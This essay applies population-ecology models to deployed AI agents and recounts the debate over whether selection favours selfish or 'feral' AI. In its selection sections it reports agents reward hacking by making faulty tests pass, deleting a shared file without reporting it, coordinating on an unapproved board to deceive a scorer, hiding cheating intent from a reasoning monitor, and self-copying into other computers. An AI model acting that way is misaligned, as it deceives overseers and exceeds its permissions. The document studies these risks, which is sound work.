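# The Population Ecology of Deployed AI Agents

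## Treating deployed AI agents as populations

Population ecology is the branch of biology that studies how the numbers of living things rise and fall, including how fast a species multiplies, what stops it, and what happens when another species needs the same food. Its models are mostly short equations, and few are specific to living things. They apply to anything countable that appears, disappears and depends on limited resources, and AI agents fit that description. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking many steps on its own and using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a code interpreter. Companies now run agents in large numbers, and agents from different companies meet on the same websites, markets and code repositories. Researchers who apply ecology to these agents hope to predict collective behavior that no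 developer planned.

An agent is adaptive when its past experience changes how it acts. An assistant that stops ordering from a shop after noticing that it always delivers late is adaptive, while a script that reorders printer paper every Monday is not. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, expect adaptive agents to have a competitive advantage over systems that cannot adapt or that wait for a human. This is a reason to expect adaptive agents to become more common.

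Many AI agents are already in use. Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that books travel, fills in forms and negotiates for its user, on September 8, 2026. Within a month and a half, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI at first offered its rival assistants, called Dots, only to subscribers paying $100 a month, then extended them in December to the $20 plan and to Europe (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). A single project can also use many agents. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes roughly 10,000 agents working simultaneously on a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. About 88 hours after the first agents started, they had a proof that a smooth flow can break down in finite time.

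### Why tests of single agents fall short

Hammond and colleagues point out that developers build and test AI systems in isolation. Such tests can't show what a million agents will do together, because agents affect one another through whatever they share, and their combined effect can differ from a million times the effect of one. Suppose a shopping assistant reloads a shop's page once a minute while it waits for a price to drop. Inspecting one such agent would reveal no fault, because the problem arises only when many run at once. A million of them would send the shop nearly 17,000 requests a second, which may well take the page down for everybody.

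Hammond and colleagues describe cases that are less mechanical. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network of systems. Agents that each serve their own user faithfully can still conflict because their users' interests diverge. A group of agents can also have abilities or goals that no member has.

In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) compare the 10,000 agents of the Navier–Stokes run with OpenAI's published multi-agent results on tasks related to cybersecurity, which stop at 16 agents. They concede that the tasks differ, but the deployed group was still about 600 times larger than the largest one in those results. This gap does not show that anything dramatic happens between 16 and 10,000 agents. The Navier–Stokes result is itself weak evidence that the number of agents matters, because 10,000 agents also use far more computing power than one. OpenAI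 reported that success on hard mathematics rises with computing power but, as Crawley and Tanaka note, did not make clear whether the extra power went into more agents or into longer work by each.

### Where the idea comes from

By the early 1990s, biologists and computer scientists in the field of artificial life were breeding populations of programs. In systems such as Tierra and Avida, small self-copying programs mutated and competed for computer time. The programs had no job outside these experiments, which were designed to study the populations themselves. In 2019, "Machine behaviour", an article in *Nature* by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, applied a biological approach to software in practical use. It proposed that scientists observe AI systems in the field, much as students of animal behavior observe animals, and that they study groups of machines and mixed groups of machines and people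 as well as single machines. The article set out an agenda for studying behavior and included no equations for population size.

Mathematical treatments first appeared in 2026. In *The Ecology of AI Risk*, Geist, Meyer and colleagues (2026) derived three indicators of risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. A few months later, Crawley and Tanaka adapted a growth equation to misaligned agents that break into computers and set up more agents there. They call their work a toy theory, meant to supply shared concepts rather than precise forecasts, which also fairly describes the field so far.

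### What to count

Every model in population ecology starts from N, the number of individuals, so using one requires a definition of an individual. An **agent population** is the set of active AI agents that share an environment, with each running system counted as one agent. Crawley and Tanaka do not count machines, processes or calls to a model as agents. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) onto another disk does not add an agent until a working system runs there. A controller and its internal subagents count as one agent as long as they act as one system.

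Deployed products show why counting models instead would be a mistake. *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that each Dot has its own cloud computer. But since November OpenAI has routed a Dot's tasks to different models according to need, so one Dot uses several models and many Dots share the same model.

Muse is harder to count. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a separate virtual machine for each user that runs two agents, Muse and a guard called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. They can be counted as two because Sentinel can refuse and Meta separates them at the system level. For a study of how assistants crowd a ticket site, counting them as one is more useful, since only Muse is trying to buy tickets. Either choice works if the analyst applies it consistently. With either choice, the number of accounts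 is not a reliable count of agents, because some people set up an assistant, try it once and never come back.

A **kind**, the counterpart of a species, is a group of agents similar enough to count together, for example because they share a model, tools and instructions. Muse is one kind, and Grok Bot, the assistant that SpaceX launched in August 2026, is another. Biologists can often separate species by which animals interbreed, but agents have no equally convenient test, and the right grouping depends on the question. A study of prices, for example, might separate assistants that have permission to spend money from those that don't. Crawley and Tanaka let agents differ from one another but assume that the mix stays the same as the population grows. This lets them use a single N, but it rules out one kind growing faster than another, so a model of competition needs a separate N for each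 kind.

### Additions, losses and the growth rate

New agents appear when a company starts new instances, when a person adopts an assistant, or when somebody (conceivably an agent) copies a working configuration to another computer. Copying costs little, and Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can spread the huge cost of training one system over millions of instances. Agents drop out when an operator shuts them down, when they exhaust a budget or lose their access, or when their users stop using them. If a company replaces an agent with one of a new kind, the old kind loses an agent, the new kind gains one, and the total stays the same.

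The **per-capita growth rate** is additions minus losses in a period, divided by the number of agents present. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok Bot had 800,000 paid weekly users in early October 2026, twice the September figure. If each user counts as one agent and the interval was about a month, the population grew from 400,000 to 800,000, a rate of roughly 1.0 per month. The same growth could result from 400,000 people joining and nobody leaving, or from 900,000 joining and 500,000 leaving, and these two populations would have very different prospects once fewer people joined.

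### Resources and the logistic equation

No population doubles every month for long, because its resources are limited. A **resource** is anything that agents use up or occupy, leaving less for other agents. For personal assistants, the scarcest resource at present is computing power, which is limited in turn by the money to pay for it. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said in November that serving Grok Bot cost too much relative to the revenue it brought in. He was answering a user whose usage allowance had run out four days early, Osmonbekov reports. Such an allowance is an access quota, which limits how much work agents can do even when the machines have spare capacity. Meta offers a free version of Muse alongside plans at $20 and $100 a month, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so paying users have to help cover the cost of serving free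 ones. User attention is also scarce. Muse checks with its owner before it sends an email or buys something, and one person can answer only so many such questions in a day.

Together these resources set the **carrying capacity**, written K: the number of agents of one kind that the available resources can sustain. The simplest equation with such a ceiling is the logistic equation, which the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst published in 1838:

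dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

The left side is the rate at which the number of agents changes. On the right, r is the growth rate per agent when agents are few and resources plentiful, and the bracket is the fraction of the capacity still free. Dividing both sides by N gives the growth rate per agent at any population size, r(1 − N/K), which falls in a straight line from r when N is close to zero to zero at N = K. Ecologists use the term "density dependence" for any such effect of population size on growth per agent.

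Take an invented assistant with r = 0.5 per month and computing power enough for K = 1,000,000 agents.

| Agents (N) | Growth per agent, per month | Change in the population, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.45 | +45,000 |
| 500,000 | 0.25 | +125,000 |
| 900,000 | 0.05 | +45,000 |
| 1,200,000 | −0.10 | −120,000 |

The population grows fastest at half its capacity and shrinks if it overshoots. Starting from N₀ agents, its size at time t is

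N(t) = K / (1 + ((K − N₀)/N₀) e^(−rt))

which traces an S-shaped curve. From 100,000 agents the invented assistant reaches 500,000 after about 4.4 months and 900,000 after about 8.8.

If engineers halve the computing power each agent needs, and nothing else is in short supply, K doubles to 2,000,000. A population that had almost stalled at 900,000 then starts to add 247,500 agents a month, even though the assistant is no more attractive to users than before. Something like this lies behind the wider release of Dots. OpenAI attributed the release to more efficient models, one of which, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, Forlini reports. Meta expects to make Muse's use of computing power ten times as efficient within a year. For software, then, K changes over time, and much of the change comes from decisions inside the company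 that runs the agents.

The term rN is also questionable. It makes additions proportional to the agents already present, which is right for yeast, because yeast cells come from yeast cells, but only partly right for assistants. Satisfied users recommend the product and paying users finance more machines, but Meta also put Muse directly into WhatsApp, and OpenAI chose to start thousands of agents on a mathematics problem. Those additions are more like stocking a pond with fish than like fish breeding. A logistic curve may fit the resulting numbers quite well even if its assumption about what causes the growth is wrong. Agents that set up further agents, the case that Crawley and Tanaka model, satisfy the assumption much better. Their equation has no ceiling, however, because they assume that computing power, credentials and systems to recruit stay plentiful over the range they consider. Leaving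 out the ceiling matters little while N is tiny compared with K, because the bracket is close to 1, but it causes large errors as N approaches K.

### Three speeds of adaptation

The logistic equation treats the agents of a kind as identical and unchanging. Adaptive agents change, and they do so at three speeds.

The fastest adaptation happens within a task, over minutes or hours, as an agent learns from its own attempts and from other agents' messages. While solving the Navier–Stokes problem, OpenAI's agents sent 2.7 million messages. The company also used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to the others. This learning is lost when the task ends unless the agent or its operator saves it.

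Stored memory and new tools change an agent over days and months. Muse remembers what it learns from conversations and acts on details its user mentioned only once, though the user can tell it to forget them. Agents that start out identical therefore become different as their histories accumulate. The system's design determines how widely a stored lesson can spread. Meta isolates each Muse from other people's agents, whereas the groups in the Navier–Stokes run were deliberately given each other's results.

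Retraining or replacing the model that agents run on can change every agent of a kind at once. Dots started in September running only on GPT-6 Astra. In early November OpenAI began sending some of their tasks to the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra, and it released the GPT-6.2 models later that month.

Evolution, the corresponding change in nature, is usually slow enough that an ecologist can treat a species' traits as constant when working out its numbers. That assumption is risky for AI agents. OpenAI moved its agents to a further-trained version of their model during the Navier–Stokes effort, which was over within a week. An r or K estimated for Dots in September may describe a kind of agent that no longer existed by December.

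## How traits spread and get selected among deployed agents

When agents change as quickly as OpenAI's Dots did in the autumn of 2026, some traits become common and others disappear. Biologists attribute much of this kind of change in living populations to natural selection, which requires three conditions. Individuals must vary, they must pass on some of their differences, and some of those differences must affect how many successors they leave. The biologist Richard Lewontin stated the conditions in roughly this form in 1970. None of them requires genes or life, so programs can meet them, as the self-copying programs in Avida do. Showing that commercial AI agents meet them takes separate evidence for each condition.

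### Variation

Agents differ in price, speed, tools and manner, but the best recent measurements are of their tendency to cheat. Reward hacking means earning a passing result by exploiting a flaw in how someone checks the work. Gray Swan, a security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one example, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes that case and gives several of the rates below.

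| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, for example), so the ranking of models with similar scores means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is too large for margins of this size to explain.

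A population's behavior depends on these differences between models and on the mix of models its agents use. Selection works by changing this mix. Suppose that 95 of the 100 agents on a website use GPT-6.2 Astra and five use Gemini 3.8 Flash, and that each agent cheats as often as its model did in the tests. The overall cheating rate is 3.9%, and the five Flash agents account for four-fifths of the cheating. If five more Flash agents replace Astra agents, the rate rises to 7.0%, although no agent has changed its behavior.

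### Inheritance

Agents inherit traits most faithfully when their weights are copied. Two agents that run on the same weights start with the same dispositions, and the weights don't degrade however many times they are copied. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, keeps most of the parent model's traits and alters a few. Prompts and instruction files are text, so anyone who sees a good one can copy it, edit it or merge it with another. Shared tools also spread traits. If a popular shopping tool puts the offers that pay it a commission at the top of its list, agents from several companies may all start to favor those offers.

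Agents also imitate each other: one reads another's code or messages and then does the same thing, without a person copying anything. This is more like culture than genetics in living populations, and it can spread a trait between agents that have no common ancestor.

Most of these routes can pass on traits that an agent acquired while working. A blacksmith's children do not inherit strong arms, because exercise changes muscles but not the DNA in egg and sperm cells. Agents have no such separation between what they acquire and what they pass on. For example, if a travel assistant finds that an airline's website rejects passenger names with accents, it might save a note about this in its instructions. If the operator then sets up 500 more assistants from the same files, all 500 start with that note. The note would not spread this way in Muse, because Meta isolates each user's agent.

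The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels count this among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (2026). Another reason is that new variants of AI can be designed as improvements, without waiting for useful mutations to arise by chance. An agent can also get its weights from one company, its prompt from a stranger and its tools from a third party. In this respect, agents are more like bacteria, which pass genes for antibiotic resistance even between species, than like animals with two parents.

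### How fast an advantage spreads

**Fitness** is how fast a kind or trait increases relative to its rivals in a given environment. For deployed agents, much of it comes from people's choices, as when users pick an assistant, operators switch to a cheaper model, or developers copy a configuration that seems to work. These choices affect which traits become common even when people care only about price. Fitness is therefore a poor guide to quality, since an assistant that flatters its users may well spread faster than one that corrects them.

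A small advantage can be followed through with simple arithmetic. Say that a variant of some assistant makes up 1% of a population. In each cycle, which can be any fixed period, the variant's numbers N₁ multiply by w₁ and the numbers of all the others, N₀, multiply by w₀. The ratio N₁/N₀ is the variant's odds, and after one cycle the odds become

w₁N₁ / (w₀N₀) = (1 + s) × N₁/N₀

where s = w₁/w₀ − 1 is the variant's advantage. The odds thus grow by the same factor in every cycle. With a 5% advantage, they have to climb from 1/99 to 1 before the variant makes up half the population, which takes

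t = ln 99 / ln 1.05 ≈ 94 cycles.

| Cycle | Variant's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 25 | 3.3% |
| 50 | 10.4% |
| 75 | 28.2% |
| 94 | 49.8% |
| 150 | 93.8% |

The share p changes by sp(1 − p)/(1 + sp) per cycle, which is 0.05 percentage points at the start and 1.2 points at the halfway mark. If all agents are alike, p(1 − p) is zero and selection has no effect. The formula depends only on relative growth, so a variant can take over a population that is dying out. If the variant loses 5.5% of its agents in each cycle and the rest lose 10%, it still reaches half in 94 cycles.

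The significance of 94 cycles depends on how long each cycle lasts. If each lasts a week, 94 cycles take almost two years, far longer than Dots kept the same models, but if each lasts an hour, they take less than four days.

This calculation also leaves out chance. A variant that starts as a single agent, rather than as 1% of a large population, usually dies out by chance even if it is better. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1927 that in a large population where the number of successors each individual leaves varies at random, such a variant's chance of establishing itself is about 2s, or one in ten here. A company that rolls out a new version to 10,000 users at once avoids this risk.

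Faulty inheritance can also stop an advantageous trait from spreading. If a fraction u of the variant's successors lose the trait in each cycle, perhaps because an operator wipes their memory, the variant grows by a factor of (1 + s)(1 − u) per cycle while it is rare. With a 5% advantage (s = 0.05), it spreads only if u is below 4.8%. Traits are lost far less often than that when weights are copied, but a trait stored in an agent's notes may be lost more often.

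Of the three conditions, differences in fitness are the most plausible but also the hardest to measure. Outsiders can rarely measure s for real products. For example, Grok Bot's published growth is in paid weekly users and Muse's is in accounts, so they can't calculate s by comparing the two.

### Cheating that spreads by imitation

Imitation can make a trait common even if its carriers leave no more successors than other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured this in 17 experiments, fixing each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

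Each agent received a programming problem with a mistake in one of its tests, so that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade agents to bypass tests or write special code for the test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if the task was impossible. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, report the faulty test, or cheat by making the test pass, for example with code that returned the wrong answer for that one input. In most team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code, labeled "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

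Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record cheated in 4 of 68 cases without it. Evidently, a change in instructions can produce a new variant without any change to a model's weights.

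When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those whose record held only honest work. One example raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The rate rose from 9% to 86% for the older gpt-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In the experiment where Vaid checked for copied text, every cheating agent had written its own code, so the agents had taken only the idea from the example.

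Rejecting the cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations: agents take an accepted cheat as permission, and any cheat they can see shows them a method. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected work supports the second. Unlike the genes of an animal that dies before breeding, a rejected method can still spread if the submission stays in the record, where other agents can read it.

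The habit of cheating persisted within a conversation but passed only weakly to a new agent through notes. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, it cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. The notes carried over less than a fifth of the original difference, so this inheritance is leaky by the standard above.

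To study how traits spread over a distance, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see six neighbors' unlabeled code from the previous round. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. In the selection formula, that means the odds grew by about 50% per round, ten times the rate in the assistant example.

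Copying doesn't explain all of this cheating. Of the 191 agents in a network that were not planted, only six sat next to the planted cheater, so imitation can explain at most 3 of the first 11 percentage points. A separate experiment suggests that the rest came from agents seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test. When agents saw six such failures, 14% of them cheated, while none of those with an empty record did. Copying probably explains more of the cheating after the first round, when agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time and the others 2%. No agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on a second programming problem, so the rate of spread on one task doesn't predict the rate on another.

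Warnings reduced cheating if they came early. When an unlabeled record included one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

Every task had a fault that agents could get past only by cheating, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The rates therefore come from an environment that rewarded cheating, and workplaces with better tests should see less of it. But agents also share such ideas outside experiments on imitation. Faisal reports that in July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to stay isolated during a cybersecurity test exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

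### Does competition favor selfish agents?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the best-known case that selection favors selfish AI agents, in the biological sense of having traits that promote their own spread at the expense of others, in the 2023 paper "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans". He argues that companies and armed forces that hand more of their decisions to AI will be faster and cheaper than cautious rivals, so competition pushes all of them to give AI more freedom. In his account, the agents that are better at gaining resources and influence, and at hiding whatever might get them shut down, will last longer, and people will deploy more of them. This can happen even if no developer wants it and the agents have no ill will.

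Animals evolve to cooperate mainly with relatives and with partners that can return a favor. Hendrycks doubted that either mechanism would protect people, because advanced AIs would be more closely related to one another than to humans and would need human help less and less. He proposed designing the agents' motives carefully, limiting their actions, and creating institutions that reward cooperation.

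Hammond and colleagues make a narrower claim about selection pressures that is easier to test. They expect selection to favor traits such as aggression and dishonesty where developers score agents by how well they do against other agents, or where agents compete for something only one can have. In other settings, the pressure may be weak or absent.

In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that well-behaved agents could lose out to badly behaved ones. They give the example of a hundred fishing boats that are told by radio to turn back because of whales. Ninety obey, but the other ten come home with a full catch, and fewer captains may turn around the next time. Bariach and Law warn that agents will soon be in the same position, without the fines and reputations that restrain captains. They therefore want as much investment in the rules and incentives of shared environments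 as in the training of individual models.

By the selection formula, if each trip raises the odds of ignoring the radio by 5%, the offenders go from a tenth of the fleet to half of it in 45 trips. Whether this happens depends on what follows each trip. The offenders become more common only if their owners spend the profits on more boats or other captains copy them, and a large enough fine makes s negative, so their share falls. Vaid's experiments had the same incentives as the harbor, with honest code failing and cheats passing, and most of the models responded as one would expect from the story.

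Cheating is less clearly an advantage in the market for agents, because customers dislike being cheated. OpenAI's models have the lowest cheating rates in the tracker, and this restraint has not driven the company out of business. This does not refute Hendrycks's argument, because customers can only punish the cheating they discover.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2025) reply to Hendrycks that populations can meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve in different ways. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. The more that intelligent beings with foresight direct it, the less it resembles evolution in the wild. They compare AI to a domesticated species bred for docility and obedience, and argue that even a ruthless market need not produce selfish AI, because people still do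 the selecting. They agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent AIs could be a grave danger if they "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision.

*Evolvable AI*, a paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, centers on a similar distinction. It separates a **breeder scenario**, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an **ecosystem scenario**, in which selection arises from an open environment without such control. Developers who generate many versions of a prompt and keep the best one are breeders. The clearest ecosystems so far are artificial-life experiments, which researchers keep safely confined.

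Müller and colleagues do not regard breeding as safe, though. Farmers selected animals for traits that don't help them escape, such as milk or coat color, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people stay in control of other species. Unless control over reproduction is perfect, it also favors whatever evades it, much as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria. The danger could arise without superhuman intelligence, since even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates mammals. Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems.

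They also answered the comparison with domestication, arguing that selection by many different parties "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the model is easy to copy, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions thrive. A company may select for docility, while a platform later selects for whatever keeps people clicking and criminals select for skill at attack.

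Boudry replied in a letter to PNAS and in a longer essay, a version of which Quillette published in May 2026 as *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that selection by many different people is still breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes produced the breeds of dog, and such variety makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type. In Boudry's view, an AI that criminals bred for attacks would do harm because of the criminals' intentions, not because of blind evolution.

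Part of the dispute concerned the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model produce a new version, and tests that version. Müller and colleagues took it as a sign that AI development was slowly becoming an ecosystem. Boudry points out that success on two sets of coding problems, both chosen by people, largely determines which agents have offspring. Boudry's argument is more convincing on this example, because selection by human judges using human criteria is breeding by the paper's own definition.

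Boudry also denies that a drive to dominate comes with intelligence. Chess programs have improved for decades and are no harder to control than they were. Such a drive would have to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, whereas AI companies retrain models that deceive people. But Boudry does expect some AI to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and thinks it would be very hard to eradicate. Boudry uses computer viruses as a guide to what would follow. Attackers and defenders have adapted to each other for decades without any virus taking over the world's computers, and parasites likewise rarely wipe out their hosts.

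In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoked the precautionary principle, by which a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective measures against irreversible harm. They repeated that breeding can go wrong, because breeders can only test how a complex system behaves and will miss rare catastrophic failures. They also argued that deception, whatever its origin, gives AI leverage over people, which could help it gain the ability to reproduce. As evidence that the danger is close, they cited experiments in which AI systems had copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They conceded that this copying was not yet a result of evolution, but held that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

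### Premises still in dispute

Both sides accept that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous. They disagree about whether selection by many people counts as control, though this is partly a disagreement about words. A more useful test is whether anybody can stop a given line of agents from being copied. OpenAI can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded, even if each of them is a breeder in Boudry's sense. Some kinds of agent can therefore be under control while others are not. In a later letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) asked for measurable criteria to settle such cases.

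There is little evidence on whether selection for ability weakens control. Chess programs are a poor guide because they can only play chess, while an agent may have an email account and a credit card. The tracker is better evidence for Boudry's view. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%, which is the kind of decline we would expect from domestication. But a benchmark is the sort of behavioral test that Müller and colleagues distrust. If an agent completes a thousand runs without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a million agents that each do one task a day could still fail 3,000 times a day.

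Boudry's claim that deception lowers an AI's fitness has a similar gap, because companies can only retrain a model to remove deception they notice. Vaid recounts a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read a model's reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward and trained agents heavily on it, the agents kept cheating but hid their intent in their written reasoning. Training had selected for cheating that the monitor could not detect. It is unknown how often ordinary training has this effect.

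The history of computer viruses shows that defenders can adapt too. But viruses that rewrite their own code generally do so to disguise themselves, and they gain no new abilities from it. An agent that could study a defense and devise a way around it would be a more capable opponent, though defenders would have agents too. Boudry's estimate of thousands of generations is also less comforting for software than for animals, because a thousand one-hour generations take only about six weeks. With inherited lessons and deliberate redesign, a population might need far fewer generations.

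We cannot use the precautionary principle to determine how soon any of this might happen. The version quoted in the reply supports cost-effective measures, but Müller, Steels and Szathmáry go further and hold that the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst outcome experts consider possible. Boudry supports their proposed safeguards against self-replicating AI and would probably ban such agents outright, so the two sides disagree in practice mostly about systems that people still breed.

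## How the artificial-life systems Tierra and Avida work

Müller and colleagues based part of their warning on decades of experiments with **digital organisms**, which are self-copying programs. In many of these experiments, no one chooses which programs reproduce, so they resemble the ecosystem scenario. Tierra and Avida produced many of the best-known results.

Before Tierra, Steen Rasmussen tried in 1990 to evolve programs by adapting Core War, a game in which programs compete for a computer's memory, so that they sometimes made mistakes when they copied themselves. The attempt failed because the programs soon wrote code into one another until no working self-copier was left, as Ofria and Wilke recount in *Avida*. The biologist Thomas Ray avoided this in Tierra by giving each program memory that the others could not overwrite. In 1993 Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown began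 work on Avida, which made the evolution of self-copying programs easier to control and measure.

### One run of Avida

A good example is the run that Lenski, Ofria and colleagues describe in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, published in *Nature* in 2003. Each organism has a genome, a list of instructions from a set of 26. Each instruction does one small thing, such as adding two numbers. The organism executes its list in order and returns to the top when it reaches the end. Any sequence of instructions can run, so a random change may make a program useless but never produces a syntax error.

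The researchers wrote the ancestor by hand. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (LaBar, Hintze and Adami, 2016) describes copying in four steps. The organism first reserves blank memory for its offspring. It then places one marker where it will read and another where it will write. Next it repeatedly runs a copy instruction, which transfers one instruction each time and moves both markers forward. Finally it splits off the finished copy as a new organism.

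The copy instruction is designed to make occasional errors. In this run, each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of changing into a different one, and each new genome had a 5% chance of losing an instruction and a 5% chance of gaining one. The ancestor had 50 instructions, so it averaged 50 × 0.0025 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.225 mutations per offspring, and about four in five offspring were exact copies.

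The world has 3,600 places, each holding one organism. A newborn goes into its parent's place or one of the eight places around it, chosen at random, and replaces whatever was there. Nothing else kills an organism. Ofria and Wilke note that when replacement is random, about half of all organisms die before reproducing. The run started with 3,600 copies of the ancestor, so the population stayed at carrying capacity and only its composition could change. With these settings, Avida is useful for studying selection but can't show how a population grows or crashes.

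Processor time serves as energy in Avida. In each time step, Avida allocates enough to execute an average of 30 instructions per organism. The ancestor needed 189 instructions to copy itself, so the run of 100,000 steps lasted almost 16,000 of its generations. An organism's share of processor time is proportional to the length of its genome, so that organisms with long genomes are not penalized for taking longer to copy. The share also grows if the organism performs logic tasks, in which it reads strings of 32 ones and zeros and outputs the correct answer. Each task multiplies the share only once.

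| Task | Processor time multiplied by |
|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 2 each |
| AND, OR-NOT | 4 each |
| OR, AND-NOT | 8 each |
| NOR, XOR | 16 each |
| EQU | 32 |

The only logic operation in the instruction set is NAND, which gives 0 only where both inputs are 1, so an organism has to build the others from it. EQU, which gives 1 wherever two inputs agree, needs at least five NANDs.

An organism that gains the ability to perform NOT through a mutation makes two copies while its neighbors make one, so its advantage s is 1. If offspring could land anywhere, the selection formula would take its descendants from one in 3,600 to half the population in about 12 generations. On a grid they spread more slowly, because offspring land next to their parents and soon crowd one another. The rewards for different tasks multiply, so an organism that performs all nine gets 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as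 much processor time as one of the same length that performs none. No assistant has an advantage of that size over its rivals, so the speed of evolution in Avida can't be used to predict the speed of change in a market.

### Tierra's shared memory

Tierra's programs sit side by side in one block of memory rather than on a grid. The block, which Ray (1991) calls the soup in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, holds 60,000 instructions. The first program had 80 instructions, and it and its descendants filled the soup after the system had executed about 400,000 instructions.

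In Tierra, a program can write only in its own part of the memory, but it can read and run code anywhere. When it needs a routine, such as the one for copying, it searches in both directions for the nearest stretch of code marked with a matching pattern. That code may belong to another program, so a program without a copying routine can reproduce by running a neighbor's. Parasites that did this evolved early in Ray's runs. Avida normally prevents programs from running each other's code, so its organisms affect one another only by competing for space and processor time.

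The two systems also differ in how programs die. Once the soup is about 80% full, a part of Tierra called the reaper removes programs from the top of a queue. Newborns join at the bottom, and a program moves up faster if its instructions cause errors. Older programs and those with faulty code are therefore more likely to die, whereas in the Avida run death depended only on where newborns landed.

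Small differences in how Tierra allocates processor time determine which programs do well. The system can give a program of length L processor time proportional to Lᵏ. If k is 1, instructions run equally often in short and long programs. Short programs have the advantage if k is less than 1, and long ones do if k is more than 1. Ofria and Wilke report that programs became steadily shorter in the first experiment because shorter programs had less to copy. Platforms that run AI agents also have rules for resource use, such as prices per unit of text.

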